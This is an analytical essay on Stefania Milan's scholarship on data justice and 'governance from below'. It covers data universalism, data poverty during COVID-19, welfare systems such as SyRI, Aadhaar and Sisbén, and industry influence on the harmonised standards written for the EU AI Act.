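# Stefania Milan on data justice and the governance of data and AI from below

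## What data justice means and where Milan stands

Stefania Milan is Professor of Critical Data Studies at the University of Amsterdam. She argues that the people whom data systems sort, count or overlook should help define, build and govern those systems, and that states, companies and experts should not decide alone. "Governance from below" is shorthand for her position that affected communities and civil society should shape the rules and systems that apply to them.

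These systems depend on datafication, the turning of social life into data that institutions and companies use to know and manage people. In *Big Data from the South(s)* (2021), Milan and Emiliano Treré, a media scholar and her co-author on much of this work, attribute its recent speed to greater computing power and advances in automation and artificial intelligence. AI is one of several factors in their account, and many of their cases are administrative, such as India's biometric identity system Aadhaar and Sisbén, a scoring system that regulates access to welfare in Colombia.

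Data justice is an approach to judging data systems by their effects on social justice, as well as on privacy and individual data rights. Welfare offers the easiest example. Suppose a government uses software to search a database of benefit claimants for likely fraud. A privacy lawyer will ask whether officials gathered the records lawfully and keep them safe. Someone concerned with data justice will also ask who is missing from the database, whose claims the software flags most often, whether claimants can contest a flag, and why the government looked for fraud rather than for people who miss out on benefits.

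Both kinds of harm occur. Milan and Treré point out that undocumented migrants in many EU countries do not appear in government data sets and so cannot get healthcare or unemployment benefits. Stronger privacy rights would not help them. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the state had data on welfare claimants and suspected them of fraud. *'Rescuing' data justice?* (Dencik, 2025) recounts how campaigners went to court over SyRI, a data-driven system for detecting welfare fraud, and won on human rights grounds.

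### From protest movements to data systems

Milan, who has a doctorate in political and social science, came to data through the study of activism. In her 2013 book, *Social Movements and Their Technologies*, she developed the idea of "emancipatory communication practices", the do-it-yourself ways in which activists engage with technology. From 2015 to 2021 she led DATACTIVE, a project on how citizens, especially organised civil society, respond to mass data collection. By 2018 its researchers had interviewed more than 120 digital rights activists, human rights defenders and software developers from Europe and the Americas (Hintz and Milan 2018, *Through a Glass, Darkly*).

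Milan and Treré launched the Big Data from the South Initiative in July 2017, at a one-day meeting of about 50 academics and activists in Cartagena, Colombia. DATACTIVE helped to fund the meeting. The "South" in the name also includes people in rich countries who resist injustice. Milan's current project, DATAGOV, runs from 2025 to 2030 and, like DATACTIVE, has funding from the European Research Council. According to *Stefania Milan*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment, it studies governance by data infrastructure in democracies after the pandemic. The project examines the state systems that many of her earlier interviewees were resisting.

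### Competing versions of data justice

Much of the debate about data justice goes back to 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks exposed mass surveillance by American and British agencies. Public debate then weighed security and efficiency against privacy. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero (2022) object in *Data justice* that this framing implied that mass data collection affects everyone equally, when its burdens fall mostly on poor and marginalised groups. Scholars who wanted a broader framing have disagreed about what the injustice is and who should remedy it.

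Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data ethics and law at Tilburg University, takes the approach closest to regulation. In *What is data justice?* (2017) she defines data justice as fairness in how people become visible, how data represent them and how others treat them as a result of the digital data they produce. She proposes three pillars: (in)visibility, (dis)engagement with technology, and antidiscrimination. The brackets matter because a person may need the state to see her, as an undocumented migrant does, and may at another time need to stay out of a database. Data Smart Schools' *What is ‘data justice’?* (2019) quotes Taylor on the needs behind the pillars, which include the ability to opt out of data collection, keep one's autonomy towards technologies that produce data, and challenge data-driven discrimination.

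On this view, injustice is the denial of any of these, and the remedy falls mainly to the people who write and enforce rules. Taylor compares data justice with the idea of justice that the rule of law requires. She challenges the basis of current data protection regulation and the growing assumption that being visible through data is part of the social contract. Siddharth de Souza and Aaron Martin (2021) later started from the same three dimensions to draw out principles for data governance, consulting civil society organisations as one party among several, alongside technology companies and policymakers in different regions.

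Richard Heeks works on digital technology in international development, and his principles are suited to assessing a particular project. He and Satyarupa Shekhar studied four initiatives that mapped slums and other informal settlements in cities of the global South. The five dimensions of their framework are, roughly, fair handling of data (procedural), fair results from its use (instrumental), people's rights over data (rights-based), who gains and who loses (distributive), and the wider relations of power around the project (structural).

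In *Exploring Data Justice* (2019), Lina Dencik, Arne Hintz, Joanna Redden and Emiliano Treré summarise what the two found. Mapping made residents and their problems visible to policymakers, which could benefit them. Outside organisations and wealthier communities gained more, so relative inequality grew. Residents could also lose control of how others represented them, while data that people might have used to hold political elites to account stayed largely out of sight. So a project can help poor people and still be unjust by Heeks's standards. Whoever runs it can fix its procedures, but fixing the structural faults requires political change outside the project, which may be why Heeks's 2017 paper on the subject offers a "manifesto" as well as a model.

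The Data Justice Lab traces data injustice to inequalities that are older than the data systems. It opened in March 2017, according to Cardiff University's *Data Justice Lab launched* (2017), with Dencik, Hintz and Redden as its first directors. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero describe bias in a welfare algorithm as a structural feature, not just a malfunction, that comes out of a long history of sorting people through stigma and exclusion. Some injustices, however, are more recent. Silvia Masiero and Soumyo Das interviewed people who depend on India's Public Distribution System, an anti-poverty scheme, after the government had brought Aadhaar into it. They identified legal, informational and design-related injustices that, as *Exploring Data Justice* reports, did not exist before datafication.

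The Lab's scholars look to affected groups, social movements and trade unions for remedies. Dencik argues that the main European responses have turned justice into a matter for individuals and markets. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals rights over information about themselves, corporate ethics codes leave the business model unchanged, and the EU's AI Act handles threats to rights largely through impact assessments and technical fixes. Dencik would rather strengthen collective bodies. She cites research on countries such as Germany and Sweden, where works councils or co-determination laws better equip employees to deal with data systems at work. She also wants a radical change in who takes part in decisions, a position very close to Milan's.

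The Lab has spread since its founding, and its home page, *Exploring social justice in the age of datafication*, now describes a virtual hub across Cardiff, Goldsmiths in London, Western Ontario and Santiago de Compostela. Dencik is now at Goldsmiths and Treré at Santiago, while Cardiff University's *Digital media and society* lists Hintz as a co-director. AI in government has become a large part of the Lab's work. It called its June 2026 conference "The Datafied State", and it has publicised a guidebook for public sector leaders on involving the public in AI governance.

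### What the field has not settled

Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero sort the disagreements using the philosopher Nancy Fraser's argument that disputes about justice often lack a shared "grammar", meaning that people disagree about what justice concerns, whom it covers and how to decide. Their answers can differ widely, as the example of the imaginary benefits database shows.

The "what" is hard to identify because the wrong might be that claimants have no share in a valuable resource, the data, that the software draws false or demeaning inferences about them, or that officials treated poverty as grounds for suspicion when they produced the records. The "who" is also hard to identify. A system can judge one claimant by patterns in other people's records, so the individual "data subject" of privacy law is a poor fit for the harm. On the "how", courts and parliaments compete with engineers who try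 to build fairness into the software. Dencik and Sanchez-Monedero doubt that technologists have the standing to settle claims of justice, and add that computer scientists have no agreed criterion of fairness to build in.

Scholars also disagree about whether just data systems are possible at all. *Exploring Data Justice* discusses the suspicion that "data justice" is an oxymoron, because data are so central to present-day capitalism that making data justice an end goal would only legitimize unjust structures. On that view, the concept is useful for little besides criticism. Other scholars keep it as an ideal that can guide reform. Activists are divided in the same way. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition in Los Angeles wants to abolish oppressive data systems, whereas proponents of "data trusts" want an independent intermediary to look after people's data for them. Milan's position has to allow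 for some reform, because people cannot help to govern a system that should not exist, but it can also allow for abolition if the affected people choose it.

### Milan and the Data Justice Lab

Milan works closely with people at the Lab but does not seem to belong to it. Neither her IPIE profile nor the Leverhulme Centre for Algorithmic Life's *Stefania Milan* mentions a post there. The institutional link is between projects. *Data Justice Lab*, an entry in the Mapping the Arts and Humanities register of British research, lists DATACTIVE among the Lab's partners.

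Treré is the main personal tie, as co-founder of Big Data from the South and a member of the Lab. Hintz is another, and in their 2018 article he and Milan combined interviews and focus groups from a Cardiff project with interviews from DATACTIVE. They argued that surveillance in Western democracies takes hold through new laws from above and public acceptance from below. Milan and the Lab's scholars also cite each other. The Lab's scholars repeat a phrase from Milan and Treré's 2019 article, which they cite, when they call for "a reparation to the cognitive injustice" done to other ways of knowing through data. Treré was an author on both sides, so the repetition is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it looks.

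Milan and Treré in turn adopted the Lab's idea of "surveillance realism". Dencik and Cable (2017), in *The Advent of Surveillance Realism*, adapted it from the critic Mark Fisher's "capitalist realism", the sense that no alternative to capitalism is even imaginable. In 2015 they ran ten focus groups across the United Kingdom, with 52 participants in total, and interviewed 11 activists from groups such as Greenpeace and the Trades Union Congress. Most of the activists had no special interest in digital rights. Focus group participants were uneasy about data collection but treated it as normal. Dencik and Cable interpreted this as resignation rather than consent, because people knew little about what happened to their data, had no control over it and could not imagine an alternative.

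In *Big Data from the South(s)*, Milan and Treré (2019) cite the concept to support a much wider claim, that social actors in general, including activists, seem to have resigned themselves to surveillance. A small British study, which its authors say is not statistically representative, is not enough evidence for that. Generalizing from it is a little awkward in an article where they object to theories made in the West and applied everywhere. But their argument does not depend on the claim, because they mention resignation mainly to contrast it with the people who have not given up.

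### Civil society as a maker of knowledge

Milan's own contribution concerns those people. She and Treré argue that most research on datafication takes the wealthy liberal democracies as its frame of reference, and so misses both the particular harms that people suffer elsewhere and the uses they invent for data. They call the underlying assumption data universalism. They propose theorising from the margins, which means treating people in disadvantaged places and groups as sources of concepts as well as of case material. They ask researchers to move "from datafication to data activism/data justice". Data activism is collective action that resists datafication or uses data for political ends. One of their examples is a database of gender violence that grew from the bottom up in Argentina, around the #NiUnaMenos movement.

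The aim is epistemic justice, which means fairly recognizing people as knowers, along with ways of knowing that dominant institutions ignore. Milan and Treré insist that giving the excluded a voice is not enough, and that epistemic justice includes an element of affirmative action against inequality. They make the same demand of researchers like themselves, who should involve communities in the inquiry where possible and treat them as "skilled learners".

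This goes further than Taylor's pillars. Taylor would secure a claimant's right to appear in the benefits database, or to leave it. On Milan's view, claimants should also have a say in what the database counts, and might bring their own records, for example of payments that officials wrongly stopped. Milan differs less from the Lab, and mostly in emphasis. Dencik endorses a call by Seeta Peña Gangadharan and Jędrzej Niklas to "decentre" technology, on the grounds that the problem and the solution may not be about data at all. Milan and Treré also want less attention to data as technical objects, but they focus on what people do with data. That focus may be less useful to a group whose real need is higher benefits.

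A harder problem is who speaks for people at the margins. Dencik reports that digital and human rights organisations dominate European policy debates, often at the expense of community groups. The activists and developers whom DATACTIVE had interviewed by 2018 came largely from that better-organised world, and they are not the migrants and benefit claimants on whose behalf the case for data justice is made. Taking part does not guarantee lasting gains either. Australia's disability insurance agency involved users in designing Nadia, an "intelligent" avatar meant to help them deal with the service. In a study summarised in *Exploring Data Justice*, Sora Park and Justine Humphry found that what users gain in the design of such a system can still be undone when an agency puts it into practice.

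## Why Milan rejects one model of data for everyone

Milan's case for letting affected people help govern data systems starts from a claim about knowledge, the objection to data universalism that Milan and Treré raised in their 2019 article. They offer a research agenda and say that it generates questions more than answers, so the article contains no formal argument. Written out as premises, though, their position comes to roughly this:

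1. Data systems have different effects in different societies, because history, law, wealth and culture shape how people build and use them.
2. The dominant theories and designs take wealthy Western democracies as the norm.
3. Theories and designs made on that assumption overlook harms that occur elsewhere, and discard what people there know.
4. Therefore the people affected should help define both the problem and the remedy.

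Data universalism is the denial of the first premise. Milan and Treré adapted the term from Anita Say Chan, who studied initiatives to "network" Peru and attacked the myth of "digital universalism", the view of technology in the global South as a copy of Silicon Valley's. Chan showed that people far from the centres of the industry did much more than replicate its plans. For Milan and Treré, the main fault of universalism is that it presents technology as outside history and society. They give the example of Araucanía in Chile, where drones and radars watch Mapuche communities that oppose corporate exploitation of their land. The same kind of drone would have different effects if it were used to survey wheat.

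The evidence for the second premise is thinner. Milan and Treré point out that most people live outside the West while the key debates about surveillance and automation still use Western concepts and concerns, but they do not survey the literature systematically. Masiero, Milan and Treré (2021), in *COVID-19 from the Margins*, add a little support by reporting that only four of the 25 most cited social science books first appeared in a language other than English. This figure shows whose books scholars read, but not that those books are wrong about data in Peru or India, which the third premise requires.

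### The five operations

Milan and Treré propose five changes in how scholars work, which they call conceptual operations. The first is to drop data universalism.

Milan and Treré also redefine the South as "the Souths", places and groups that suffer discrimination or resist injustice. An undocumented farm worker in Italy therefore belongs to one of them, as does a Mapuche villager. Geography still matters in this scheme, because old and new inequalities of power remain visible in data infrastructure, for example. They add that there are several Norths too.

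Milan and Treré also propose engaging with decolonial thought, a largely Latin American body of work that puts colonial history at the centre of questions about whose knowledge counts. They want scholars to see the extraction of data as part of a long history of dispossession and to take the demand for repair seriously. Writing in the same journal issue, Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias use "data colonialism" to describe the present stage, in which companies exploit human life through data as empires once took land and resources for profit. Milan and Treré are sympathetic to decolonial thinking but cautious, citing Kiran Asher's warning that it can become a simple reversal that treats everything modern as bad and everything traditional as good. They want it to draw on feminist work about how race, class and gender combine.

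The fourth operation is the shift from data as technical objects to data activism. It follows the example of Jesús Martín-Barbero, a Spanish-Colombian philosopher who shifted Latin American media research from media institutions to what people did with media in bars, squares and homes. Milan and Treré want researchers to make the same shift while keeping in mind that infrastructure limits what people can do.

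The last operation concerns "imaginaries", people's shared ideas about what data are for and could be for. Researchers should look for people who can picture an alternative, unlike those resigned to surveillance. In their 2021 handbook chapter, Milan and Treré mention #AbolishBigData, a slogan that connects datafication with the abolitionist tradition.

All five are instructions to researchers, and none covers how a ministry should design a welfare database or who should sit on the committee that approves it.

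### From knowing something to having a say

Suppose undocumented migrants know why their neighbours avoid a clinic. A health ministry that wants to reach those neighbours has a good reason to ask them. It could send interviewers, learn that people fear the registration form, and change the form, while still making every decision itself. The ministry would have used the migrants' knowledge without giving them a share in the decision. So the first three premises support consultation, but the conclusion goes further.

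The missing premise is the democratic principle that people should have a share in decisions that seriously affect them. Milan and Treré come close to stating it in *Latin American Visions for a Digital New Deal*, where they say that a "dialogic and participatory approach" must be at the centre of any decision-making that concerns people. They take the idea of dialogue from Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who wanted teachers and learners to meet as equals, and say they don't mean to downplay expertise. But they assert the principle more than they defend it. Epistemic justice supports it only partly. The 2019 article connects epistemic justice with people's ability to contest what others decide and to form alternatives, but a claimant can contest a decision that she had no part in making.

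The democratic premise does not depend on the others. If an identity database worked the same way in Delhi and Amsterdam, the residents of both cities would still have a claim to take part in governing it. The premise is universal, which is consistent with rejecting data universalism, because data universalism is a mistake about how datafication works and the democratic premise is about what people owe one another. But someone who thinks that elected governments and their experts already give people enough of a share in governing data will not change their mind on hearing that migrants know things officials do not.

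The claims about knowledge add the prediction that systems will work better when affected people help to define them. Milan and her co-authors have tried out these ideas most fully on the pandemic.

### Data poverty in the pandemic

In 2020, governments and newspapers tracked COVID-19 on dashboards of tests, cases and deaths. Milan and Treré (2020), in *The Rise of the Data Poor*, argue that these numbers determined which countries and groups other people worried about. They call harmful invisibility in data "data poverty" and describe two kinds.

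One affects whole countries that cannot produce reliable statistics or test their populations. At the start of the outbreak, only two countries in the World Health Organization's African region could test for the virus. Milan and Treré fear that people will take missing data to mean there is no problem, or that governments without their own figures will adopt predictions from very different societies. They mention Mexico's president, who urged people to keep living as usual, and Brazil's, who dismissed the pandemic as "hysteria". Brazil is an awkward example because, by their own account, the death toll there was already rising, so its president had figures and ignored them.

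By the middle of May 2020, 44 countries in the African region could test for the coronavirus. Milan and Treré welcome this, but it complicates their argument. A laboratory test detects the same virus everywhere, and part of what those countries had lacked was standard equipment. This kind of data poverty calls for more of the ordinary statistics and testing, which outside help can provide without a new theory of datafication.

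The other kind of data poverty affects people who are missing from official records, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Milan and Treré list undocumented migrants, homeless people, sex workers and others in the informal economy. Recovery plans and unemployment subsidies often excluded them, and their absence from the figures allowed rumours to spread. In Italy, most hospital patients were white while undocumented migrants had no access to health care, and this contrast prompted racist comments and calls for action against migrants.

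A hypothetical example shows how good figures can hide this kind of data poverty. Suppose a region has 1,000,000 residents, of whom 50,000 are unregistered and receive no emergency aid. Aid reaches 98% of the 950,000 registered residents, or 931,000 people. Officials see only the people on the register, so their dashboard shows 98% coverage, although true coverage is 93.1%. The unregistered make up 5% of residents but about 72% of the 69,000 people without aid. If officials then reach every registered person, the dashboard will rise to 100%, but the same 50,000 people will still receive no aid.

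A statistician could suspect the error without consulting anyone, for example by comparing the register with a household survey. But people who avoid the state often avoid its surveys too, and counting them would not explain why they stay away.

### When visibility is dangerous

Many people have good reasons to stay off registers. Milan and Treré acknowledge that invisibility is often "a blessing" for people who survive on informal or illegal work. If migrants without papers register for medical care, for example, the police may be able to find them.

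In *The Dilemma of Undocumented Migrants Invisible to COVID-19 Counting*, Pelizza, Milan and Lausberg suggest "protected visibility" as a way out of the dilemma. Officials would collect only the data they need for a stated purpose, and people would have a right to have their data deleted afterwards. Health records would stay in systems that cannot exchange data with security databases. Migrant-led organisations, shelters and unions would join in the counting, because counting gives power to whoever does it.

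Their most encouraging example is Portugal, which temporarily gave foreigners with pending applications the same access as residents to health care, welfare and bank accounts. But these applicants had already made themselves known to the state, so the 50,000 in the calculation might well have gained nothing from the measure. Protected visibility also depends on a promise that a later government could break, and migrants have to judge how much to trust it.

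The argument for participation is probably strongest here. An epidemiologist can estimate the medical benefit of registration, but whether it outweighs the risk depends on how likely deportation is and how much a person has to lose by it. The people who would bear that risk have the best claim to decide whether to accept it.

### The standard human and techno-solutionism

Milan explains the tendency to miss such people with the idea of a "standard human", the person designers and policymakers assume they are working for. *Tech-Based States of Emergency*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), quotes her as saying that this figure rests on "a partial and exclusive vision of society". The idea is Milan's own, not part of her work with Treré. *Data activism*, the European Commission's CORDIS record of DATACTIVE's publications, lists her as the only author of the 2020 article with the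 phrase in its title.

PRIO applies the idea to Singapore and argues that the designers of its contact tracing app had a standard human in mind. Foreign epidemiologists praised the country's contact tracing programme as a gold standard, but in April 2020 infections surged among migrant workers in crowded dormitories, whom the authorities had been slow to test. Remote schooling in Peru is perhaps a clearer case. Its standard pupil had internet, television or radio, and according to Milan and Treré, it left behind families who had none of them.

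The same 2020 article connects the standard human with techno-solutionism, the belief that a technical product can solve a social or political problem. Techno-solutionism also occurs in rich countries. Siffels and Sharon (2024), in *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, examine the contact tracing app that the Dutch government announced in April 2020 to relieve overburdened human contact tracers. The app came out six months later without being adapted to the problem, which had changed drastically by then.

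Siffels and Sharon support their charge of techno-solutionism by identifying that mismatch. The label alone would not be enough, because *Technological Remedies for Social Problems* defines techno-solutionism neutrally, as a technology-driven approach to social problems with an optimistic view of science and engineering. It adds that critics must give further reasons for condemning any particular use of it. Milan's reason is usually that the product fits some people and fails others, which evidence can support or refute.

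### Food rations in India and welfare scores in Colombia

India's Public Distribution System supplies subsidised food, and many recipients have had to prove their identity through Aadhaar, usually with a fingerprint. Milan and Treré write that biometric welfare "may have" made people go hungry when the risk of infection from fingerprint checks interrupted the distribution of rations. They do not estimate how many people this affected.

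Their article with Masiero, which has a different emphasis, reports that several Indian states suspended the biometric check during the pandemic, which also reduced the danger that it would wrongly turn people away. Both accounts may be true of different places or weeks, but the hunger is still only a possibility.

The better evidence concerns normal times. Masiero and colleagues cite research in which biometric checks reduced the rations going to people who were not entitled to them, but also denied rations to people who were. A designer has to decide which error to worry about more. Masiero and Das, who interviewed recipients, call it a design-related injustice that such schemes concentrate on keeping out people who are not entitled. A household that lives on rations would probably weigh the two errors differently from a finance ministry, and no technical standard can settle which of them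 is right. This is a reason to give recipients a share in the decision as well as to improve the fingerprint readers.

India also offers some evidence for the other side, because much of the remedy there came from the government. A 2013 national food security law had widened the ration system's coverage, and the government was able to give poor households double rations from its excess stocks.

In Colombia the problem was opacity. The government extended the reach of Sisbén, its welfare scoring system, during the pandemic. Milan and Treré call its algorithms faulty and say that the design of such systems makes it virtually impossible for citizens to claim their social rights, correct mistakes or have a say in decisions. Their essay does not show how often Sisbén scores people wrongly, but their complaint about opacity does not depend on that. Masiero and colleagues cite a study by López of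 a Colombian subsidy scheme that cross-checked existing databases and left households unsure how officials had decided their cases.

Published criteria and a working appeals process would solve much of this, and any defender of individual data rights would also want them. Milan's position adds something when claimants dispute the formula itself, for example because it counts a possession the family needs for work as a sign of wealth. An appeal can establish that officials applied the formula correctly, but it cannot easily change what the formula treats as poverty.

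### How different are the Souths?

The most direct challenge came in the same journal issue as the 2019 article. Segura and Waisbord (2019), in *Between Data Capitalism and Data Citizenship*, share the article's scepticism about generalising from the North, but they warn against essentialism, the belief that "the South" has a fixed character of its own. They also doubt that data activism there is necessarily different. Data activism in Latin America draws heavily on rights law that developed in Europe and the United States, and many of the organisations involved are national chapters of international groups. It has also worked through ordinary legislation, such as Brazil's 2014 civil rights law for the internet.

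Milan and Treré had anticipated part of this. They deny that the South is intrinsically better than the North and accept that processes in the two are often the same. Differences, they write, "should not be assumed but thoroughly investigated". This is a good answer to the charge of essentialism, but it weakens the first premise to the claim that data systems may have different effects in different societies. The weaker premise is still useful, because it means that somebody has to check each place to know whether a design will work there.

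Segura and Waisbord also criticize the idea of data colonialism. They argue that colonialism took lands and populations by physical force, which is not comparable to a digital company's terms of service. They also argue that companies do not want everyone's data. Only 54.4% of Latin Americans used the internet in 2015, and they interpret this exclusion as a sign that capitalism selects the people who are worth monitoring and ignores the rest. Milan and Treré's later work is closer to this view than their 2019 article was. In the Digital New Deal essay, they say that data colonialism might look like a "luxury problem" beside the pandemic's death toll, and they concentrate on people who are missing from the data.

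A broad category can also group people who need opposite things. The Souths include both a sex worker without papers, who may want fewer official records of her life, and a family with a wrong Sisbén score, who want better ones. In a note to the 2019 article, Milan and Treré concede that their plural definition risks "false equivalences" between distinct experiences of oppression, but say that no alternative is free of complications.

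They have since added a second term, "the margins", borrowed from the Colombian media scholar Clemencia Rodríguez, who uses it as shorthand for complex inequalities of power. Masiero and colleagues argue that the term leaves room for differences, since survivors of domestic violence are silenced differently from undocumented migrants. But "the margins" is no narrower than "the Souths", and neither term distinguishes among the groups it covers. A single seat for "marginalised people" on a governance committee therefore could not represent both the sex worker and the family.

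Milan and Treré also warn against romanticising communities and want scholars to explore indigenous knowledge in all its contradictions, although their own praise for the "vibrant creativity" of the margins tends towards romanticism. Communities have their own hierarchies. Masiero and colleagues cite a study by Masiero and Buddha of a digital welfare scheme in south India whose design reproduced oppressive relations of class and caste. Local participation could also reproduce these relations if a dominant caste spoke for the whole village.

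Other scholars have looked for better theory in Latin America. *Critical data studies with Latin America* (2024) goes beyond data colonialism to the region's older social thought. It discusses Lélia Gonzalez's account of how several forms of oppression work together, and relates Enrique Dussel's ethics of liberation to data justice and data commons. It also applies the work of the dependency theorists, who criticised the idea that development follows a single evolutionary path, to data sovereignty and the overexploitation of labour. The article treats Latin America in relation to other countries rather than as an isolated case, which partly addresses Segura and Waisbord's worry. It also treats the region as a source of theory, as Milan and Treré had asked.

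Dependency theory also suggests that local participation has limits. A community might win a real say over its welfare database and still have no influence over the foreign company that owns the software, or over the terms on which the government buys it.

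## Her critique of rule by states, firms and experts

Even when a community has a real say over its welfare database, a ministry and its contractor may have settled the important questions years earlier, when they designed the software. In *Talking to Machines*, Milan (2024) describes "governance by data infrastructure", a form of rule that relies on regulatory data infrastructure. She uses the latter term for data systems, such as digital identity, that monitor people or make decisions that public officials once made.

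In Milan's account, a government first hands a public task to a data system. Her opening example is SyRI, which combined sensitive data from 17 databases and gave Dutch welfare claimants risk scores between 2014 and 2020. These scores partly replaced investigators' judgement about whom to investigate.

A company often builds the system, and its staff define categories such as "household" or "suspicious pattern". Milan calls these contractors "regulatory agents", a term from Sandra Braman, and argues that they take control away from civil servants and elected legislators. Officials then use the results to watch people or decide what they get, and it becomes harder to hold anyone responsible. The people SyRI scored did not know about it, so they could not object. Milan adds that these systems need machine learning to combine scattered data, which makes them even more opaque.

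She also thinks such systems are hard to remove. Governments and companies keep finding new uses for them, and after a while nobody can opt out. Parents, for instance, can do little to stop a school from collecting data on their children.

Digital identity combines all of this, because it can link one check of who someone is to banking, healthcare and food subsidies. In a hypothetical case, a country introduces a digital identity for filing taxes and hires a company to build it. The enrolment form requires a permanent address, which makes duplicates easier to catch. Few people object, since hardly anyone without an address pays income tax. Three years later the banks and the health ministry adopt the same login because it already exists. A man who sleeps on friends' sofas now cannot open an account or book a doctor, and the clerk cannot help him because the booking screen requires an identity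 number. He is excluded because the contractor made the address a required field for another purpose, without any minister deciding that homeless people should lose healthcare.

### What Milan expects to happen

Milan predicts that in the long run governance by data infrastructure will move power from the state to the private sector, increase inequality and damage people's ability to act as citizens. In the abstract of *Afterword*, another piece from the same year, Milan (2024) writes that this form of governance brings industry "to the kernel of the state".

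The prediction about inequality has the best support. Milan cites research showing that disadvantaged people often suffer the worst consequences of these systems. She also reports that successive versions of Colombia's Sisbén checked population records for inconsistencies to reduce the number of people who could claim benefits. In her view, this also turned poverty from a political problem into one of technical design.

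Milan uses "citizen agency" to mean people's ability to make sense of the world together and act on it politically. This agency is more collective than individual. Algorithms also group people, but by predicted similarity. A thousand claimants with the same risk score share a grievance, but they have never met and do not know they are a group, so they have difficulty organising.

The claim about sovereignty is weaker, at least judging by her own examples. In her account of SyRI, no company takes power from the Dutch state, and the system gave officials more power over claimants. A government can gain control over its residents while losing control to its suppliers, but building all its own software would solve only the second problem. SyRI also ended after campaigners won in court, so a long-established institution could still hold the government to account, although it took years.

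Milan's comparison also needs a baseline, because human officials refuse people unfairly too and don't always give reasons. Whether a data system weakens accountability depends on how accountable officials were to claimants before it was introduced, which she does not try to measure.

Milan's central concept, regulatory data infrastructure, is still developing. Milan (2024) called it a "work-in-progress notion" in *Theorizing Regulatory Data Infrastructure*, for a lecture in May 2024. Her examples of data infrastructure include city dashboards, police biometrics and the commercial gender classifiers in consumer facial recognition, but it is not obvious that the classifiers do anything officials used to do.

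### DATAGOV's comparison

Milan's DATAGOV project, which has a grant of 2.5 million euros according to the University of Amsterdam, is meant to develop these ideas. It compares the European Union with Brazil, India and South Africa to study how data infrastructure changes citizenship, state sovereignty and inequality in each. The original plan covered biometrics, digital identity and health technology. The university's *DATAGOV Kick-off at Framer Framed* shows that the researchers had added education technology by the project's kick-off on 27 March 2026. They use qualitative methods and participatory methods based on citizen science, in which members of the public help do the research.

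The project is too young to have settled anything, and *Navigating governance in a data-driven world*, the European Commission's CORDIS record of the grant, gives aims and methods but no findings. Its choice of countries is good for testing Milan and Treré's objection to data universalism. Their objection would be weaker if digital identity excluded the same kinds of people for the same reasons in India and the EU, and stronger if the effects varied with law and history.

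The stated aims are less impartial. They include exposing the private sector's growing influence on the welfare state, and they presuppose that these systems spread "at high societal costs". A fair test would include some systems that seem to have worked well, such as one that got benefits to people whom local officials used to turn away.

### Task forces and vaccine certificates

Milan's critique of experts is mostly about the pandemic. In their essay on a Digital New Deal, Milan and Treré object that governments worldwide relied on "expert committees" and ad hoc "task forces" that operated beyond democratic control. They argue that the resulting measures took away communities' power to define what care meant during a pandemic, and that governments then accused people who could not comply of being reckless. A street vendor with no savings, for instance, could not stay at home for a month,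 and nobody had asked her what she would need to do so.

The example suggests that consultation could have improved the rules, but the criticism of the committees is too broad. A committee that advises a minister is under democratic control, even if nobody elected its members, because the minister answers to parliament. The criticism is stronger where the experts' advice was secret, or where ministers treated it as a decision and declined to defend it themselves.

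Milan also criticised the digital vaccine certificates used during the pandemic. *Promises made to be broken* (2021), which she wrote with Linnet Taylor, Seda Gürses and Michael Veale, calls digital vaccine certification "hyperrealistic immunity theatre" in its full title. That criticism is partly about whether certificates work, so medical evidence is relevant to judging it. A certificate proves that someone had an injection on a certain date, but how well the injection protects other people in a restaurant depends on the vaccine, the variant and the time since the dose.

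Milan's later argument about infrastructure gives a separate reason to worry, even about certificates that work perfectly. Once every restaurant has a scanner and every resident has a code, a government can use them for other purposes.

### Who writes the standards

Milan includes standards organisations, alongside designers and vendors, among those who gain power from algorithmic systems. She had already studied them with Niels ten Oever in *The Making of International Communication Standards* (ten Oever and Milan, 2022), a review that runs from the telegraph to the internet and 5G. They argue that a theory of standardisation has to be a theory of power as well as of technology and institutions. They distinguish control over capital, control over practice and control over "rationalities", which roughly mean who can afford to take part, who runs the work, and whose way of seeing the problem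 prevails. They do not think any of the three fixes the outcome in advance, and they ask whether the public interest has a role.

The EU's AI Act is a current test case. It requires, for example, that the remaining risks of a high-risk AI system be "acceptable", and leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that give those who follow them a legal presumption of compliance with an EU law. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The evidence about this committee is not Milan's, and applying her and ten Oever's three forms of power to it is an inference from their work.

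The best-known figures come from *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The investigation identified 143 people who appeared to be involved in the committee. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

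The investigators found most of these people by searching LinkedIn, because CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) put the registered membership at more than 200, so the count probably missed over a quarter of the experts. The count may overrepresent business, because consultants have a commercial motive to advertise a committee seat that civil servants lack, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to suspect bias. If all the missing members came from outside business, the corporate share would fall to about 39%. That is unlikely, and the Commission accepted at the time that industry had a majority.

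In its reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission cited a questionnaire from the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is closer than it sounds to Corporate Europe Observatory's earlier count, in which 45% of the people were not from companies or consultancies. Some of the "independents" may also be people whom Corporate Europe Observatory would have classed as consultants. The detailed results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders cannot check them.

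Counting individual participants may be the wrong measure anyway, because the national standards bodies hold the votes. Some of these bodies publish their membership, so the figures for them are more reliable than those from the LinkedIn search. Corporate Europe Observatory found that 30 of the 52 members of the Dutch AI committee came from industry, and that two of the 89 members of the British one came from civil society. A multinational can join the national body in each country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made very similar points and turned out to have the same line manager.

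This is good evidence of power through capital. Control over practice is visible in who drafts the texts. JTC 21 draws on international standards from ISO and IEC, and corporate representatives edited six of the seven whose editors the investigators could find. The dispute over rationalities was about the word "risk". In ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management, it means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. A participant said that the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit.

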